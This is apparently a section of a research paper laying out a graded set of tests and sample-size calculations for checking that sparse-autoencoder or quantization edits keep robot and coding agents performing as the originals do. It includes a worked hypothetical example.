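The tests below start with the one that needs the fewest resources, so that a team can stop early if a tool fails badly. Published work already uses some of them on agents. The rest are either proposals or interpretability versions of a test that people have so far used only on compressed agents.

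| Test | What it rules out | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A hook that changes nothing | The software causes the effect | Proposal; Bukhari and colleagues do something similar for quantization |
| 2. Per-step fidelity on the original's states | Large errors in familiar situations | Standard |
| 3. Per-step fidelity on the edited agent's states | The match breaks down once the agent drifts | Chen and colleagues for quantization; a proposal for SAEs |
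| 4. Paired rollouts with reconstruction only | The tool loses something the task requires | Jin and colleagues; the equivalence margin is a proposal |
| 5. Control edits of equal size | Any disturbance this large has the same effect | Jin and colleagues, Grant and colleagues |
| 6. Success by horizon and error budget | Short tasks or a tolerant environment hide the damage | Jang and colleagues for quantization; a proposal for SAEs |
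| 7. Error rates by type | Equal success hides more mistakes, or different ones | Jang and colleagues for quantization; a proposal for SAEs |
| 8. Perturbed conditions | The tool works only where the task is easy | Bukhari and colleagues for quantization; a proposal for SAEs |

**A hook that changes nothing.** A hook is code that intercepts an activation and writes something back. Even an empty hook, which returns exactly what it received, can affect an agent, for instance by making the network use routines that round numbers differently. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same unquantized $\pi_{0.5}$ file in two programs. The scores were almost equal on LIBERO, but on LIBERO-Plus the policy scored 3.7 points lower in one program than in the other. Anyone who compared a quantized policy in the lower-scoring program with the original in the other would have attributed the whole gap to quantization.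 A team should therefore run the agent twice without the hook and once with the empty hook, and check that the hooked run differs from the two unhooked runs no more than those two differ from each other. The agent with the empty hook then serves as the baseline for every later test.

**Fidelity on the original's states.** Besides the average, the team should report the largest errors, the errors at near-ties, and the share of rollouts that contain at least one different action. It should also check that the measure responds to a mistake that obviously matters. Cheung and He tested their world models this way, replacing the true action with one from another moment. Prediction error rose 29-fold on PushT but only about twofold on Cube, where almost all the measured error came from the decoder. For an SAE, the team can substitute the reconstruction from a different step. If the score barely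 gets worse, the measure doesn't distinguish a good reconstruction from a useless one.

The score at this stage helps the team decide which versions to run first. A mediocre score is no reason to reject the tool, since OpenVLA-OFT tolerated much larger reconstruction errors than X-VLA.

**Fidelity on the edited agent's states.** The edited agent acts while the original processes the same inputs without controlling anything. Chen and colleagues made such comparisons on states from their 2-bit policies, giving both networks the same observations and random noise. Without shared noise, even two copies of the same policy would produce different movements. The team should compare this score with the one from the second test at the same stage of the task. A large increase means that the edit does more damage in the situations it leads to.

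Strictly, every new version of a tool needs its own rollouts for this test. But Chen and colleagues found that a second round of calibration made little difference, so the old recordings are probably enough for a first check of a slightly retuned SAE.

Paired rollouts measure the hooked success rate by starting the original and edited agents from the same positions and, where possible, using the same random seeds.

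As a control, Jin and colleagues moved the activation in another direction by the same distance as the SAE edit. They recalculated that distance at every step so the comparison stayed fair when the feature's activity changed. Grant and colleagues used a random-direction control on a physical robot arm. When they wrote activations recorded during one task into the policy during another, the arm switched to the recorded task in all 26 rollouts with one arrangement and in 18 of 26 with another. It never switched with a random direction or no edit.

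Equal-sized controls show whether a feature matters but not what it is for. Jin and colleagues chose features that became active at particular events in one task, then suppressed each feature in that task and in a different one. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and by 17.3 on the other. In $\pi_{0.5}$, it fell by 24.0 and 26.9 points, respectively. These features are probably involved in movements that many tasks share, so naming them after the original event would be misleading.

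The team should also retrain the SAE with different random seeds. In pairs of SAEs trained this way, at most two of the five top-ranked features matched. Yet with each of three SAEs, removing top-ranked features from the last layer of the action expert lowered success by an average of 67 to 89 points on starting positions not used to rank the features. The evidence that the policy needs something in this layer is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular feature.

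The team should group tasks by the number of decisions the original agent needs, because the length of the edited agent's rollouts depends partly on its mistakes. If the environment limits the number of failed actions, the team should also report success under smaller limits, preferably from new rollouts rather than projections from old logs.

Error categories need to be chosen carefully. Calling a missing tool and entering a wrong customer number both produce a "not found" message, but Jang and colleagues counted these errors separately because quantization affected them differently. They also excluded refusals that correctly enforced a rule of the shop. To find mistakes that produce no error message, such as deleting the wrong item from a list, evaluators have to check the final state or read some transcripts carefully. For a robot, useful categories include stalls, dropped objects and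 repeated grasps.

Perturbed test conditions should be hard enough to expose a weakness in the edited agent, but the original agent must still succeed often enough for a drop in success to show. When Bukhari and colleagues moved the camera, the unquantized UniVLA policy succeeded in only 5.0% of rollouts, so quantization could hardly make it worse. Conditions in which the original succeeds 97% of the time are too easy, because it rarely faces a decision that a small error could change.

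### How noisy is a success rate?

Even an unchanged agent gets different scores from one run of a benchmark to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times in each of 12 configurations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at a sampling temperature of zero, which should make a model always pick its most likely token. One agent scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at that setting, because small numerical differences changed a few early tokens and the runs then diverged, as they can after an edit.

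In small samples, this noise can look like a real effect. *QuantVLA* reported a 1.5-point gain from quantization across 200 robot episodes. Bukhari and colleagues calculate that 200 episodes can reliably detect only differences of more than 9.4 points, and they measured a 0.2-point loss across 2,000 episodes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task on which a change seemed to raise the score by 0.3. When the researchers repeated the runs, the agent scored 0.8 every time, with or without the change.

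The number of rollouts a team needs depends on the smallest difference it cares about. Suppose the original succeeds 95% of the time and the edited agent 93%. To detect this difference with 80% probability, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each agent needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.95\times0.05+0.93\times0.07\bigr]}{0.02^2}\approx 2{,}200$$

rollouts. The 1.96 comes from the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% probability of detection. The brackets contain the variance of the two success rates for a single rollout. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of rollouts.

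### What pairing saves

When both agents start from the same positions, most rollouts end the same way. Only the positions where one succeeds and the other fails carry information about the difference. If a share $d$ of the pairs have different outcomes and the success rates differ by $\delta$, the number of pairs needed is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,d}{\delta^2}.$$

For a two-point difference, this gives:

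| Pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 390 |
| 4% | 785 |
| 6% | 1,180 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 11.3%, as with independent rollouts | 2,200 |

The first row is the best case, in which the edit turns success into failure in 2% of the rollouts and never does the reverse. If the edit also turns some failures into successes, more pairs have different outcomes and the team needs more rollouts. A team can reuse the original agent's rollouts as the baseline for every version of the edit, as long as the software stays the same.

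Pairing helps little when outcomes vary even without an edit. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same policies on identical episodes on three kinds of graphics processor, and the outcomes agreed in 90% to 99% of cases. At 90% agreement, an edit's effect would have to be distinguished from the 10% of outcomes that change without it. The first of the eight tests measures this background rate.

Coding agents are less stable. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one that solved 34.4% of 500 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If problems are independent within a run, two runs of the same agent have different outcomes on about $2\times500\times0.015^2=22.5\%$ of problems. Outcomes on unrelated problems would differ in 45% of cases, so pairing by problem about halves the number of rollouts needed. But detecting a two-point difference would still take about nine full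 runs of each agent, or 4,500 rollouts per agent, and a one-point difference would take about 36 runs.

### Showing that two agents are equivalent

A nonsignificant difference between the edited agent and the original may only mean that the team ran too few rollouts, so it doesn't show that the edit is harmless. To show that the two agents are equivalent, the team first decides how large a difference it would tolerate. It then tests two hypotheses: that the edited agent is worse by at least this margin, and that it is better by at least this margin. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it may call the agents equivalent within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely inside the margin.

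Jang and colleagues used this procedure with a margin of 7.5 points, and three of their ten nonsignificant differences failed it. That margin would be too generous for a robot policy that succeeds 95% of the time, because it would allow failures to more than double. The team must fix the margin before it sees any results, or it can choose one that the data satisfy.

If two agents both have a true success rate of 95% and 4% of pairs have different outcomes, a test needs about 860 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that their success rates are within two percentage points of each other. If only losses matter, the team doesn't have to rule out a gain of more than two points, and about 620 pairs are enough.

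Rare events need a separate calculation because a two-point margin on task success provides almost no information about them. If an edited agent deletes no files in 300 rollouts, its true deletion rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of rollouts). To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the team would need about 3,000 rollouts without a deletion.

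### Resampling by task

Rollouts of the same task resemble one another, so 456 rollouts of 114 tasks contain less information than rollouts of 456 different tasks. With $m$ rollouts per task and a correlation $\rho$ between them, the variance of the average success rate is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for independent rollouts. The figures for the coding agent above imply a correlation of about 0.5. With four rollouts per task, the variance is then 2.5 times as large, so the 456 rollouts give about as much information as 182 independent ones.

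Jang and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole tasks. They draw 114 tasks at random with replacement, keep all four rollouts of each, and recalculate the result. They repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks cancels much of the variation in difficulty, but an edit may still affect some tasks far more than others. When Jin and colleagues removed a feature throughout 180 rollouts on 12 tasks, the agent always failed some tasks and never failed others. Those rollouts give a precise result for the 12 tasks but a rough estimate for any others. Repeated runs of a single task provide no evidence about other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that, on one coding task, detecting a model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling apart agents with the same model takes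 39 to 113.

A claim about a method for building tools also has to account for variation among the tools it produces. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically improve agents, where each independent run builds a new agent. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, detecting a difference of 3.4 points between methods takes 19 runs per method, and detecting one of 1.2 points takes 152. Similarly, showing that a new SAE training method preserves behavior better than an old one requires testing several SAEs from each, while a claim about one published SAE requires testing only that SAE.

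Teams that test many features should correct for the number of tests. At the 5% level, 50 features with no effect would produce two or three apparent findings. Gains can be accidental too. In one of Jang and colleagues' ten comparisons at 8 bits, the quantized agent scored significantly higher than the original, by 9.7 points, which they attribute to chance.

### One tool, three claims

A hypothetical team has trained an SAE for a middle layer of a robot policy. It wants to claim that the policy works normally on the SAE's reconstructions, that it still does when the camera moves, and that feature 212 controls grasping. The team tests the policy on 40 tasks with 50 starting positions each, for 2,000 pairs. Before testing, it sets a margin of two points.

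The original succeeds in 1,900 rollouts, or 95%. A second run from the same positions without the hook differs from the first in 42 outcomes, and a run with the empty hook differs from the first in 40. The software therefore seems to have no effect, and about 2% of outcomes change between runs even without the hook.

On recorded states, the reconstructions have an FVE of 0.99 and change the gripper's movement by 0.8 mm on average. Reconstructions from the wrong step change it by 30 mm, so the measure can detect bad reconstructions. On the edited policy's own states, the average error is 1.0 mm, which gives little sign of drift.

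In the paired rollouts, the edited policy fails from 44 positions where the original succeeds, and succeeds from 36 where the original fails. Its success rate is 0.4 points lower, and 4% of pairs have different outcomes. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04-0.004^2}{2000}}\approx0.0045,$$

or 0.45 points. The 90% interval runs from −1.1 to +0.3 points, and resampling by task widens it to −1.4 to +0.6. It still lies inside the margin, so the first claim passes for these tasks in standard conditions.

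The team can't make the same claim for long tasks alone. Across 500 pairs on the ten longest tasks, the edited policy loses 17 successes and gains 12, a difference of −1.0 points with an interval from −2.8 to +0.8. This neither confirms a loss nor rules out one larger than the margin, so the team needs more rollouts of long tasks. Stalls also rise from 4 to 6 per 100 rollouts, although the policy usually recovers from them.

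With the camera moved, the original policy succeeds in 1,600 of 2,000 rollouts. The edited policy fails in 220 of those 1,600 but succeeds in 100 where the original failed, so its success rate is 74% rather than 80%. The interval for the difference is −7.5 to −4.5 points, which is entirely outside the margin, so the second claim fails. The action error is now three times as large on the edited policy's own states as on the original's, which suggests that drift contributes to the drop in success.

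To test its claim about feature 212, the team uses a residual-preserving edit in 400 rollouts. Removing the feature lowers success from 95% to 61%. An edit of equal size in a random direction lowers it to 93%, and the most disruptive of 20 other directions lowers it to 84%. The size of the edit therefore doesn't explain the whole drop. But removing the feature does equal damage on tasks where the robot only pushes objects, so the team can't justify calling it a grasping feature. The team can claim only that, in standard conditions, removing feature 212 disrupts this policy more than the other equally large edits the team tried.

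### Objections to the protocol

Rollouts take a lot of compute, which Jin and colleagues give as a reason why their own tests covered so little. The trajectories in Bjarnason and colleagues' study used about 426,000 tokens each. At that rate, 2,200 rollouts of each of two agents would take about 1.9 billion tokens. Most of these rollouts are needed to rule out a small difference, and a collapse can be detected with far fewer. If OpenVLA had kept its 68% success rate with the SAE in place, the probability of ten failures in a row would have been about 1 in 90,000.

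Recordings can replace rollouts only under strict conditions. To guarantee that success changes by at most two percentage points, Pinsker's inequality requires the KL divergence summed over a whole rollout to stay below 0.0008 nats, which few edits will achieve on long tasks. Many teams can't afford enough rollouts to show equivalence within two points, especially for agents that work for hours, but they can still use a wider margin and report it. With 100 pairs of rollouts, of which 10% have different outcomes, the 90% interval extends about five points on either side of the measured difference.

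A second objection is that agents can recover from errors, so the protocol's main measure may miss the errors that matter. Success rates do have this problem, which is why the protocol also includes error types, smaller error budgets and the length of successful rollouts, though it can still miss damage that nobody thought to measure. Errors that an agent corrects don't falsify a claim that it completes its tasks, if that is the only claim and the agent will have the same chances to recover in use. They are more of a problem for researchers who want to study the errors themselves. An SAE that doubles the number of failed tool calls would give them many failures that the original agent would not have had, even if both agents finish equally often.

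A tool can preserve an agent's success without preserving the computation that produced it. Rollouts on the usual tasks can show that a tool has lost something necessary, but no number of them can prove that the computation is the same. Evaluators need to find conditions in which different mechanisms would produce different behavior. Grant and colleagues describe an unedited policy that reliably put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimeters, the soup ended up on the floor. The original task could not distinguish a policy that looks for the basket from one that moves to a remembered position, because both would succeed.

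Their attempt to find the mechanism inside $\pi_{0.5}$ is harder to interpret. They recorded activations during one task and wrote them into the policy during another, and the robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that the activations encode positions in the workspace rather than the idea of a task. But the edit replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert at all 50 action positions, which left little computation to adapt the movement to the new scene. Any policy might replay the old movement under such an edit. The same edit at earlier layers would better test how the policy chooses where to go.

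Researchers can avoid much of the problem by using edits that keep the error term, such as residual-preserving edits, so that the agent works normally until someone changes a feature. Such edits don't need to pass the fourth test when the claim is only that changing a feature changes behavior. They still need control edits and rollouts, because the changed feature can lead the agent into new situations.

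The error term also makes negative results hard to interpret. If removing a feature has no effect, the policy may not use it, or the part the SAE missed may contain the same information. The agent's success doesn't show that the SAE's features are enough to explain what it does, either. A replacement model with stored error terms would have to recompute them at every step by running the original network on each new input. This is practical, but the original network would still do whatever part of the work the replacement can't.
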